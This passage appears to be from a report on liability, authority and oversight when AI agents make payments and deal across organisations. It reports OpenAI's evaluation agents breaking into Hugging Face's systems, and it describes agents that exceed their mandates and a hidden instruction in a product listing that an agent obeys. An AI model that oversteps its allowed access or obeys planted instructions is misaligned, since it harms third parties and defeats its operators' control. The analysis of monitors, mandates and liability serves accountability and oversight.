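Banks can fairly complain that they are accountable for systems they cannot examine. In the UK survey, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems, according to Lewis Silkin. The FCA acknowledged in April that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit the firms' own risk frameworks (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026)).

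The Mills Review warned that opaque AI systems whose behaviour drifts over time could make it harder for a regulator to identify who was responsible for an outcome (TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that regulators generally hold firms accountable for AI from outside suppliers, but that this becomes harder when the supplier manages a more autonomous system (Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026)).

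The usual reply, as with senior managers, is that the bank chose to deploy the system. The FSB says that an institution may decide against a supplier's system if it cannot bring the risk within its limits. A bank can also check a model's work without seeing inside it. The bank in the example could have caught the update by counting invoices. The firms that asked the Bank of England for more emphasis on testing and monitoring also argued that validating a complex model could no longer depend on understanding its inner workings. After arguing this, firms can hardly use a model's opacity as an excuse for not monitoring its output.

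The reply is weaker where the bank had little choice. In the UK survey, the three largest providers of model access accounted for 54% of reported relationships with such providers. Global News reports that 76% of industry respondents to the Cambridge survey relied on OpenAI. A small bank has little power to negotiate with a supplier that large, and changing vendors may not help if the new vendor uses the same model.

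A bank can test its own agent, but it can't learn from those tests how many other banks would fail with it if the model they share went wrong. That is a good reason to supervise the largest suppliers directly, as well as the banks that use them.

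## Who is bound and who bears the loss when agents deal across organisations

The manufacturer writes its own payment policy, names the approvers and keeps the records. When its payables agent deals with another company's agent, the manufacturer controls only its own side of the transaction. Suppose the supplier has an agent that sends invoices and tells customers when the supplier's bank details change. This agent has told the manufacturer's agent to pay the EUR 480,000 into the account ending 9920, which belongs to a criminal.

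The manufacturer cannot set limits for the supplier's agent, choose who approves its messages or read its logs, and the supplier cannot make the manufacturer phone before paying. Each company may have a named owner for its agent, a sensible mandate and complete records, and the money can still be lost. If the manufacturer's treasury and payables teams disagree about whose mistake it was, the chief financial officer can decide, but if the two companies disagree, only a court or an arbitrator can.

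Blycha and colleagues call this problem the "legal attribution gap". Technical standards already let agents identify themselves to one another, but do not establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Blycha and colleagues propose entering every agent in a register that ties it to a legal person. For now, companies depend on their contracts and on law that courts developed for people and for simpler software.

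### When an agent's act binds its company

The law generally treats what an AI agent does as the act of the company using it. If a supplier's agent offers a 2% discount for early payment and a manufacturer's agent accepts, the supplier probably has to honour the discount. South African law has recognised agreements made through automated transactions since 2002, according to ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026).

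The outcome is harder to determine when the agent exceeds its mandate. Suppose the manufacturer also lets an agent order spare parts for up to EUR 20,000, and the agent orders EUR 60,000 worth. Nobody at the manufacturer authorized that order, but the supplier has never seen the mandate. It received the purchase order from a system that had sent it valid orders for two years, and it shipped the parts.

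Under the legal doctrine of "apparent authority", a company can be bound by a human representative who had no actual authority if the company itself led the outsider to believe that they did, and the outsider reasonably relied on it. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director acted as the company's managing director although the board had never appointed him to that post. The board knew and let him carry on, so the Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay the architects he had hired.

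The impression of authority has to come from the company, because representatives cannot give themselves authority by claiming to have it. This rule is useful for AI agents, which can confidently claim almost anything. If the manufacturer's agent writes "I am authorized to place this order", that should carry little weight. The supplier has a better argument if the manufacturer gave the agent an official ordering address, told suppliers to deal with it and paid for its earlier orders.

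The supplier also loses the argument if it knew about the EUR 20,000 limit or had good reason to suspect one. The manufacturer can therefore protect itself by stating the limit in its contract with the supplier and naming the person who must confirm larger orders. A limit that appears only in the manufacturer's own mandate helps decide who inside the company has to explain the order, but it may give the manufacturer no protection against the supplier.

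Apparent authority does not fit an AI agent well, because software is legally a tool rather than a representative. A court could avoid this difficulty by treating the purchase order as the manufacturer's own statement and asking what a reasonable supplier would have understood by it. Either approach probably leads to the same result for an ordinary-looking order of EUR 60,000.

They may differ when the order is bizarre. If the agent orders EUR 600,000 of gaskets, enough for 30 years, the supplier ought to wonder whether something has gone wrong. Under the optional Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

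Courts have good reason to lean towards binding the company that deployed the agent. An employee who wrongly claims authority may have to compensate the outsider personally, at least under English law. An AI agent has no money to pay such compensation, so if the EUR 60,000 order does not bind the manufacturer, a supplier that has already shipped the parts may be able to claim only from a manufacturer that denies any contract. The manufacturer may also accept the order by keeping and using the parts.

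### Quoine v. B2C2

In the gasket order, the outcome depends on what the supplier knew. But if the supplier's agent accepted the order overnight, no human at the supplier knew anything about it. The best-known decision on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned trading programs that followed fixed rules.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also traded on it as a market-maker, continuously offering to buy and sell so that other users could trade easily. It did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. B2C2 was a smaller market-maker whose software traded with very little human involvement.

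On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update its market-making program to match. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether for each other. By 19 April so few existing offers were left that the exchange's system flagged two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine as possibly unable to repay, and automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best price available.

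B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given its software a fallback price to use when the exchange showed too few offers to calculate one. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. With no cheaper offers left, the exchange matched the two customers' orders with B2C2's, and 13 trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

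Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's own terms said that a filled order was irreversible.

One of Quoine's main defences was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that the two customers had mistakenly believed they were buying at something close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known this.

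Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract. They agreed that the two programs had formed valid contracts although nobody knew in advance that they would trade, or at what price. They then looked for the relevant knowledge in the programmer's mind, because B2C2's software was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input, so it did only what Boonen had set it up to do. The majority asked two things about the moment when he programmed the fallback price:

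- Did he know, or should he have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept that price?
- Was he trying to take advantage of such a mistake?

The majority also considered what Boonen knew after he finished writing the code. It would have counted if he had learned of the problem on 18 April and left the software running to profit from it, but he did not know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price unlikely.

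The majority also found that the customers had mistakenly assumed that Quoine's exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. But B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet, because a programmer can hardly ever know in advance that every future trade at some price will result from a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's staff had largely answered that question when they saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine a message about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine cancel the trades.

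Mance preferred equity because it would let a court refuse to undo a trade if an innocent buyer had since acquired the bitcoin. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but B2C2 did not argue that these sales prevented cancellation.

The majority's approach makes sense for an exchange, where people have agreed to let programs trade without a final check and goods are resold within seconds. Mance's approach seems better suited to the manufacturer and its supplier. If their agents agree overnight on 30 years' supply of gaskets and someone notices the next morning, cancelling the order harms almost nobody. It would be odd to hold the manufacturer to the order because the supplier's programmer had not considered such a case.

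Mance also raised a problem with apparent authority that neither side had argued. Quoine's system, rather than the two customers, had placed the orders, and one customer's account did not hold most of the bitcoin the system sold for it. He doubted whether Quoine could have had apparent authority to sell assets its customer did not own. A bank whose agent trades for its customers could face the same question.

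### Whose knowledge counts when the agent is a language model

The Singapore majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic. A language model can give different answers to the same message, and its developer did not write a rule for each situation. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, asks whose state of mind matters with such systems. The trial judge in Quoine's case had expected the law to develop further for software that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

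Suppose the manufacturer's agent misreads a quotation and orders 5,000 motors instead of 500, and the supplier's agent accepts. The developer of the supplier's model has never heard of the supplier. The vendor wrote the agent's general instructions, perhaps without knowing that the supplier sells motors. The person who owns the agent's mandate knows what a normal order looks like, so it makes most sense to ask what that person knew. The majority's wording allows this, because it refers to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm".

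A company might decide that it is safer not to look at what its agent agrees to, and the law only partly discourages this. The Singapore court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, so a mandate owner who switched off the alerts for strange orders might still be found to have known. But a mandate owner who was just busy may have known nothing, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the owner should have known and that the supplier behaved unconscionably. The Quoine decision does not bind courts outside Singapore, so a court elsewhere might start from Mance's test.

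### Authorized and unauthorized payments

A payment brings the sending bank into the dispute, and usually a receiving bank too. Under payment law, the first question is whether the customer authorised the payment. In the UK, a bank generally bears the loss if a thief steals a customer's login and makes a payment, because the customer did not authorise it. A customer who is tricked by a criminal into making the payment has still authorised it. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank normally has no duty to question a clear instruction from its own customer.

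Giving an agent a budget falls between these two cases. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis of UK rules by the law firm Pinsent Masons, uses the example of a customer who lets an agent spend GBP 100 a month and so has agreed to the budget but not to any particular purchase. The firm suggests regulators might split authorization into two stages, first asking whether the customer gave the agent authority and within what limits, and then whether each payment stayed within those limits. If a payment did not, the company that deployed the agent might have to take some responsibility.

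The manufacturer already treats a mandate in much the same way. But the bank usually sees only the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the customer authorized. If the manufacturer's agent uses a valid login to pay an employee EUR 9,000, the bank has no reason to think anything is wrong. The manufacturer will also struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorized, because it gave the agent the login.

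It is sometimes unclear who made a payment. In the UK, licensed companies called payment initiation providers can start a payment from a customer's bank account with the customer's explicit consent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard asks who has "initiated" the payment if a provider uses an AI agent that decides when to pay. The firm considers the provider responsible for its own system, but that does not settle how the provider and the bank should divide a loss.

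UK and EU rules also require "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. The customer must prove their identity with at least two independent elements from different categories: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). An agent has no fingerprint and should not know the PIN. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that the customer could complete these checks once and give the agent an electronic permit limited in time and scope. The law firm notes that no current rule explicitly covers authentication by anything other than a person.

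OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, announced on 13 November 2026, mostly avoids the problem for now. Its agent can find a product and prepare the purchase, but the user approves each one with a check such as a fingerprint. ENSafrica reports that OpenAI may later let users approve purchases in advance within limits. A fingerprint given on Monday would then show that the customer had set those limits, but not that they wanted the running shoes the agent bought on Friday.

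### Splitting the loss between two banks

UK regulators have already changed who bears the loss from one kind of authorized payment. In "authorized push payment" fraud, a criminal persuades someone to send money to an account the criminal controls. Under Payment Systems Regulator rules, the sending firm must in most cases reimburse the consumer, up to GBP 85,000, and the receiving firm must cover half the cost.

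Freshfields thinks regulators might take a similar approach to fraud involving AI agents, although it offers this only as an analogy. The equal split makes sense for the existing fraud because both firms could have acted to stop it. The sending firm could have noticed that its customer was behaving strangely, and the receiving firm gave the criminal an account.

When an agent is involved, another company may have been better placed to prevent the loss. If a criminal hides an instruction in a product listing and the agent obeys it, the weakness may lie in the agent's software, yet the existing scheme imposes no obligation on the developer. Pinsent Masons expects that regulators would have to decide which losses qualify and whether the developer should bear primary responsibility for some of them. Freshfields suggests that banks could meanwhile share the risk with agent developers by contract.

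The analogy is even weaker when nobody committed fraud. If an agent misunderstands its owner and buys 40 office chairs instead of four, the seller's bank has done nothing wrong and has no obvious reason to pay for half of them.

The scheme would not help the manufacturer in any case, because it protects only consumers, very small businesses and small charities. Even if it did apply, its GBP 85,000 cap is far below the EUR 480,000 loss. Companies of this size generally have to settle such losses through contracts, insurance or the courts.

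UK authorities accept that the present rules may not be enough. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the FCA said in March 2026 it would consider whether payment regulation had to change for AI agents, and describes consent and liability as unresolved across the industry. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, named handling disputes and assigning liability among the biggest issues. Buckingham Capital Consulting reports that the government, in its proposals for reforming payment services, asks about authentication and liability for agents' payments. None of this yet establishes how a bank should handle an agent's instruction.

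### Whether to accept an agent's instructions

In its guidance of 24 November 2026, the FCA left firms to decide whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and asked them to weigh the liabilities they might take on by doing so. The Paypers reports that firms should also work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

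A bank could refuse all such payments, but a customer who finds agents useful may then give one their password, and the bank would mistake the agent for the customer. Chia Der Jiun, managing director of Singapore's central bank, warned consumers on 19 November not to give agents their banking logins, according to The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?*. Chia also said that many financial institutions had not yet set up terms or channels through which agents could use their services.

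A bank that accepts agents openly can set conditions. For example, it might allow payments of up to GBP 200 to shops the customer has used before and ask the customer about everything else. But if it knows that an agent is paying and still applies checks designed for people, it will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have expected the resulting problems. Freshfields gives the example of fraud systems that raise an alarm when many payments arrive in quick succession, which may be routine for a legitimate agent. The bank has to adjust the alarm without making fraud easier.

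The FCA's Consumer Duty also protects retail customers by requiring firms to deliver good outcomes for them. Freshfields asks whether this could oblige a bank to accept agents if its customers want to use them. The duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, which gives a bank reasons to hesitate. According to The Legal 500, the FCA has said it will work with firms and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability.

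Some Asian markets have the same gap. Ben Charoenwong of the business school INSEAD compared how payment rules in India and five Southeast Asian countries, as of 8 September 2026, covered stolen credentials, purchases that exceed the customer's instructions, and payments that go wrong during processing. The Paypers' *Pine Labs launches agentic commerce research* reports that most of the markets had rules for unauthorized payments caused by fraud, but none clearly covered an agent that used valid credentials to buy something outside its mandate.

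Charoenwong wrote the study for Pine Labs, a payments company that sells technology for agents' purchases, and it covers only six Asia-Pacific countries. Still, the finding matches what lawyers say about the UK and South Africa. He places the gap between contract law, the law on representatives and payment rules, each of which covers part of the problem. He suggests testing any new system by whether the customer can prevent, pause and reverse an agent's purchase. Reversal is difficult to offer for an instant transfer.

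### Who bears the loss of the EUR 480,000

The manufacturer has now paid EUR 480,000 into the account ending 9920, and the real supplier has received nothing. The usual starting point is that a company that pays the wrong person still owes the right one. To avoid paying twice, the manufacturer has to show that the supplier was responsible for the false details.

The customer has a reasonable argument, because the details came from the supplier's own agent. If the supplier had told customers that this agent would notify them of account changes, it gave the agent apparent authority, or something very similar. A message from a criminal with a lookalike email address would be different, because the supplier would have done nothing to make it believable.

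But the manufacturer's own policy treats changed bank details as suspicious. If the manufacturer skipped the call, the supplier can argue that relying on the message was unreasonable.

A US dispute between two car dealers shows how a court might treat a case in which both sides could have done more to prevent a fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), hackers broke into the email account of a manager at the selling dealer and sent the buyer false payment instructions. The buyer sent the hackers about USD 736,000 meant to pay for 20 cars. A lower court ordered the buyer to pay again. The appeals court sent the case back for trial because the outcome depended on whether each dealer had taken ordinary care and which had been better able to prevent the fraud. No AI agents were involved, but the reasoning would easily apply to cases where they are.

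The table gives the likely position between the two companies if a criminal used a forged email to plant the false details in the supplier's agent. The companies' contract or national law could change any of these answers.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer skipped the call | The manufacturer, or at least a large part of it | Evidence that the supplier had ignored warnings about its agent |
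| A criminal compromised the supplier's agent, and the manufacturer called the known number, where the supplier's staff confirmed the details | The supplier | Another warning that the manufacturer ignored, such as a bank's notice that the name and account did not match |
| The manufacturer's agent exceeded its mandate by paying without the call or the group treasurer's approval | The manufacturer | A clause in the contract that makes the supplier liable for false details from its agent |

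The call is less useful if the supplier has automated its phone line, because an AI agent answering might read the new account number from the same corrupted record and confirm it. The manufacturer would have followed its policy, and the supplier would struggle to argue that the payment was careless. But the manufacturer would do better to insist on speaking to a named employee.

An agent can also exceed its mandate without causing any loss. Suppose the new details were genuine and the manufacturer's agent paid the real supplier without approval. The manufacturer owed the money, so it generally can't claim it back. It should still find out how the agent managed to pay.

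The manufacturer's bank will probably not refund the payment in the first two cases, because the group treasurer authorized it and the bank sent it to the account named in the instruction. It may also refuse in the third case if the agent used a valid login. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check before a euro transfer whether the payee's name matches the account number, and warn the customer if they do not match. A bank that failed to make the check could be liable. Business customers can opt out of the check when they send payments in batches, which a payables department may have done to save time.

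The two companies could have avoided most of the argument with a clause in their contract. Under such a clause, for example, no change of bank details would take effect until the supplier's finance director had confirmed it by phone, and the supplier would bear the loss if the director confirmed false details. Both companies would then have one rule to follow, which their separate policies cannot give them, although neither agent would be more reliable.

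### When developers' agents entered other organisations' systems

The supplier and the manufacturer chose to do business with each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to deal with them, so no contract divided the risk, and no question of apparent authority arose.

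Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and published a technical report in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Even with that many agents involved, OpenAI was clearly accountable because it had built them and was running the test.

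OpenAI then had to account for its conduct to outsiders, including at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October. A parliamentary hearing can make a company explain itself in public but does not normally award damages, which a court can do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, cites the Hugging Face incident. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state also alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

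Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability does not give its developer a defence, even if nobody chose the target or planned the attack, because in negligence law only the kind of harm generally needs to be foreseeable. Now that several companies have published reports of incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, a company that deploys one should expect this kind of trouble. This argument seems right and would apply to the manufacturer as well as to OpenAI, although a payables agent with a EUR 10,000 limit creates a much smaller risk than hundreds of agents trained to attack computer systems.

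A stricter rule would make the deploying company pay for any harm its agent causes, however careful the company had been. Whether the law should adopt this rule is unsettled. The rule would spare a victim such as Hugging Face having to prove carelessness using records that only the developer holds. Blycha and colleagues worry that companies would stop using agents if they had no practical way to limit or insure their liability. But if a company cannot find an insurer for its agent, that may be a sign that the agent is risky.

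## Proving authority and sharing controls between organisations

A company that receives a message from another company's agent has to decide whether to act on it long before a court could decide who bears a loss. To decide safely, it needs to know:

- which institution stands behind the agent
- what that institution lets the agent do
- whether the agent's mandate is still valid
- who approved this particular act

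When the supplier's agent announces a new account ending 9920, the manufacturer has to confirm that the message came from the supplier and not an imitator. It also needs to know whether the supplier lets this agent announce account changes or only send invoices, whether the supplier has since suspended the agent, and which person at the supplier approved the change.

Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that before an agent can act as a counterparty in conventional finance, a bank has to identify and screen the customer, open an account and settle who is liable for what. But those checks mostly happen at the start, and a company may change its agent's mandate every week. One payment can also pass through several firms' agents, so Gong argues that every significant step has to stay within the original mandate.

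### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases that a user approves on the spot and purchases that an agent makes after the user has left.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example of the second kind. A user lets an agent spend up to USD 200 on a particular pair of gold trainers at one shop, within an hour. The purchase then goes as follows:

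1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the payment mandate limits the amount and the payee.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs conventional software instead of a language model, shows the user both mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so nobody without the matching private key can use them.
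3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop replies with a signed checkout for USD 199.
4. The agent signs "closed" versions of both mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's checkout, which ties the permission to this cart and this price.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and issues a payment token for the purchase.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout.
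7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The language model chooses the shoes, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional software to do all the verification. If the shop is unsure whether an item meets the user's conditions, it can bring the user back to approve the purchase in person.

The same idea protects the shop. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, the agent's platform signs a copy of the checkout that already includes the shop's signature, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Neither side can later change the price undetected.

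### What AP2 leaves unproved

A valid mandate shows that the holder of a certain key acted within signed limits. It does not show who the agent is, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide. The user may not have signed the limits, because AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key. The shop then has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed.

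Authority is harder to prove for a company than for a shopper, who is committing their own money. A payables clerk at the manufacturer has no authority to commit EUR 480,000, but if the clerk signed a mandate for that amount, the signature would be genuine and the software would accept it. AP2's payment mandate has fields for the payee, amount, payment method and date, but none for the signer's position in a company. A supplier would also need evidence of the signer's authority, such as a statement from the manufacturer listing who may sign and up to what amount.

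The payment mandate also identifies the payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, but not by a bank account. A payment to the manufacturer's supplier would therefore satisfy the limit on payees whether the money went to the account ending 4417 or the one ending 9920, and another check would have to catch the difference. This omission matters more for bank transfers, which are still on AP2's roadmap, than for cards, which it supported first. AP2 lets users of the protocol define new limits, so two companies could add one for the account number.

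Organisations that share a payment limit would have to define it carefully. AP2 expresses the limit as a whole number of cents, yet one of its own examples gives the maximum as 100.50. Two companies that read such a limit differently could differ by a factor of 100 on the amount allowed.

A user may change their mind before a mandate expires, and the expiry time does not show this. A shop also cannot see whether an agent has already used a single-use mandate elsewhere. AP2 forbids the agent to try a second purchase until it has received a rejection of the first. If every purchase went through the credential provider, the provider could enforce this rule.

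AP2 does not cover how an agent passes its mandate to another agent or how to resolve disputes. The mandates and receipts can show what each participant saw, but a wallet company investigating a complaint may hold only the payment half of these records. It has to get the checkout half from the shop or the shopping agent, and either may be the party it is investigating.

### Card networks and delegated credentials

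Card networks have an advantage in sharing rules between organisations because merchants and banks already follow the networks' rules. But PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised.

To fill this gap, Mastercard developed the Verifiable Intent framework with Google. It aims to create a shared record of the actions a user has approved, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Eco describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as adding a signed identity to an agent's web requests, and considers it a complement to AP2.

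EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for card payments, is working on permissions that cover more than one purchase. Suppose a user gives an agent a budget of GBP 300 a month, and the agent spends GBP 180 at each of two shops. Each shop sees a purchase within the budget, but the total of GBP 360 exceeds it. EMVCo's draft framework, which was open for comment until 30 September 2026, proposes "Intent Services" to keep a shared, up-to-date record of what the consumer authorised. EMVCo may later add a way to identify agents.

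Delegated credentials start by identifying the person behind the agent. According to its own press release, Proof, a US identity company, verifies someone's identity and issues a certificate that ties that person to everything their agent does. This would help the manufacturer identify whom to ask about a message, but proving a clerk's identity does not give the clerk any authority.

| Scheme | What a counterparty could check | What it would still have to take on trust |
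|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Whether a purchase fits the signed limits | Who the agent is, and whether the signer may commit a company |
| Verifiable Intent | What the user approved | Whether the user had authority to approve it for an employer |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent sent a request | Whether the request matches the user's instructions |
| EMVCo's Intent Services (draft) | What the consumer authorized and how much of it is left | Which agent is acting, unless EMVCo adds this |
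| Proof's certificates | Which verified person authorized the agent | Whether that person had the power to do so |

A counterparty could combine several of these schemes if they worked together. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). The FIDO Alliance has taken in both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, but its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the alliance's specifications as still in development. A company that built its controls around any of these schemes today would probably have to rebuild some of those controls.

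### What an outsider can see on a public ledger

A public blockchain offers another kind of proof, because anyone can read it without asking either party for its records. Gong and colleagues tested how much these records can prove by examining payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service when requesting it. The payments ran on a blockchain called Base and used USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar.

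In August 2026 the researchers collected 1,700 recent transactions linked to 18 publicly listed addresses of facilitators, services that submit x402 payments for others. Of these, 1,507 had succeeded, and the researchers kept the 1,193 that used USDC's function for payments the payer has authorized in advance with a signature.

For each of the 1,193 payments, an outsider could verify the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, when the authorization was valid, the nonce, and when the payment settled. That is more than most companies can learn about each other's bank transfers. A supplier, for example, could not deny having received a payment at its own address.

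The ledger did not show whether an institution had granted a mandate, what its policy was, which checks the payment had passed or whether the buyer received the service. It did not show who controlled either address, so one person could have controlled both. It also did not show that an AI agent was involved, since an ordinary script can make the same payment.

The 1,193 payments were not a random sample. They totalled about USD 471, with a median of 10 cents and a maximum of USD 25, and one recipient accounted for 61% of them. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how companies would use such a ledger for large invoices. The list of missing evidence is more widely useful because it depends on what the ledger records, not on the size of the payments.

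A company could fill some of the gaps by publishing a hash of each mandate on the ledger. A counterparty could then check that the mandate it received matches the hash. Gong and colleagues caution that such an entry shows only how someone has configured the system, not whether the institution validly approved the mandate.

### Agents that follow their own rules and break a shared one

Even perfect proof of authority covers one agent and one act at a time. Several agents can each stay within their mandates and still together cause an outcome nobody authorized.

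*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by three researchers at the bank Santander's AI lab, starts with a simple lending example. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. A cautious lender marks down uncertain estimates. Leaving out random error:

score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

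Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60, and caution is set at 0.3. The first has an uncertainty of 0.30 and scores 0.51. The second, who has a thin file, has an uncertainty of 0.65 and scores about 0.41. If the lender approves scores of 0.45 or more, it accepts the first and refuses the second. The lender's fairness check tests only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, so it does not flag the refusal.

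The researchers then simulated 200 credit components over 400 steps and ran the simulation 20 times. All the components became more cautious in response to the same signal about losses on the loan portfolio. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points, which the researchers had set as the acceptable limit, to 41, while every component kept passing its own check.

Another control monitored the approval gap across all 200 components. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the control cut the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This kept the gap at 5.2 points.

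A single component using this formula would also refuse more thin-file applicants, although the title suggests that the agents discriminate only as a group. Comparing approval rates between groups would have revealed the problem in that component. The simulation is therefore better evidence that checks on procedure can miss bad outcomes than that many agents create a new kind of harm. The researchers also built the rising caution into the model and gave their control immediate and accurate access to the gap, which a real bank might not have. They acknowledge that the result does not estimate effects in real lending.

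A second simulation tested whether a monitor could give earlier warning by comparing the agents' overall mix of actions with the expected mix:

M₂ = 1 − D ⁄ log 2

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 if the mixes match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. In half of the test runs, the agents' behaviour drifted until they took a prohibited action too often. The M₂ monitor typically raised the alarm 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. But the researchers had made the permitted actions shift first, which favoured M₂. A payables department could still use the idea. If payments to recently changed accounts rose from 1% to 6% of the total, somebody should look into it even if each payment followed the rules.

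The paper also describes a failure involving more than one agent, in which valid permissions combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorized. The supplier may let one agent read emails about account changes and another notify customers. The manufacturer may let one agent update supplier records from such notices and let the payables agent pay whatever account is on record. Each agent does only what its owner allows, but together they let a criminal's email redirect a payment without any person looking at it, and no one at either company can see the whole chain.

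Checking every possible chain in advance is unrealistic. The researchers cite a proof about the problem of deciding whether a group's decision process can produce an outcome for which no member is responsible. It shows that this problem belongs to a class with no known efficient general solution.

### Harm that no single bank can see

Banks could have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose 20 banks each let a treasury agent move up to EUR 200 million a day, and all 20 agents react to the same news by withdrawing that amount from one investment fund. Every bank has kept to its limit, but together they have withdrawn EUR 4 billion from the fund in a few minutes. Similarly, if ten lenders use the same model and it wrongly refuses one kind of applicant, those applicants cannot get a fairer answer from another of the ten.

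This concern is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Santander simulation modelled the components of one institution. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* includes propositions about risks that spread through networks of organisations or affect many at once, but leaves testing those propositions to future research.

It is also unclear who would act. The Santander researchers' control works only if someone can see all the significant actions, measure the harm quickly and reduce the agents' authority. A chief risk officer may be able to do all three inside one bank. If 20 banks are involved, each bank can stop its own agent but sees only its own payments. The banks could share their plans, but competitors that tell each other how they intend to trade may break competition law.

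### Six ways to share control

Companies and regulators have several ways to fill this gap, and some of them already exist.

| Remedy | Who owns the shared policy | Who could stop an agent | Who would pay for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between two companies | Both companies | Each can stop its own agent and ignore the other's | Whichever company the contract names, up to any cap |
| Scheme rulebook | The payment scheme | The scheme or a member bank, by refusing its payments | The members, as the rules divide it |
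| Shared registry | The registry's operator | The agent's owner or the operator, by suspending its entry | The companies involved, unless the operator accepts liability for errors |
| Joint incident reporting | Whoever collects the reports | Nobody directly, although a warned company can stop its own agent | Reporting pays for nothing |
| Insurance | The insurer, through its conditions | The insured company | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
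| Regulator-led framework | The regulator or the legislature | The regulator, through the firms it supervises | Whoever the new rules make liable |

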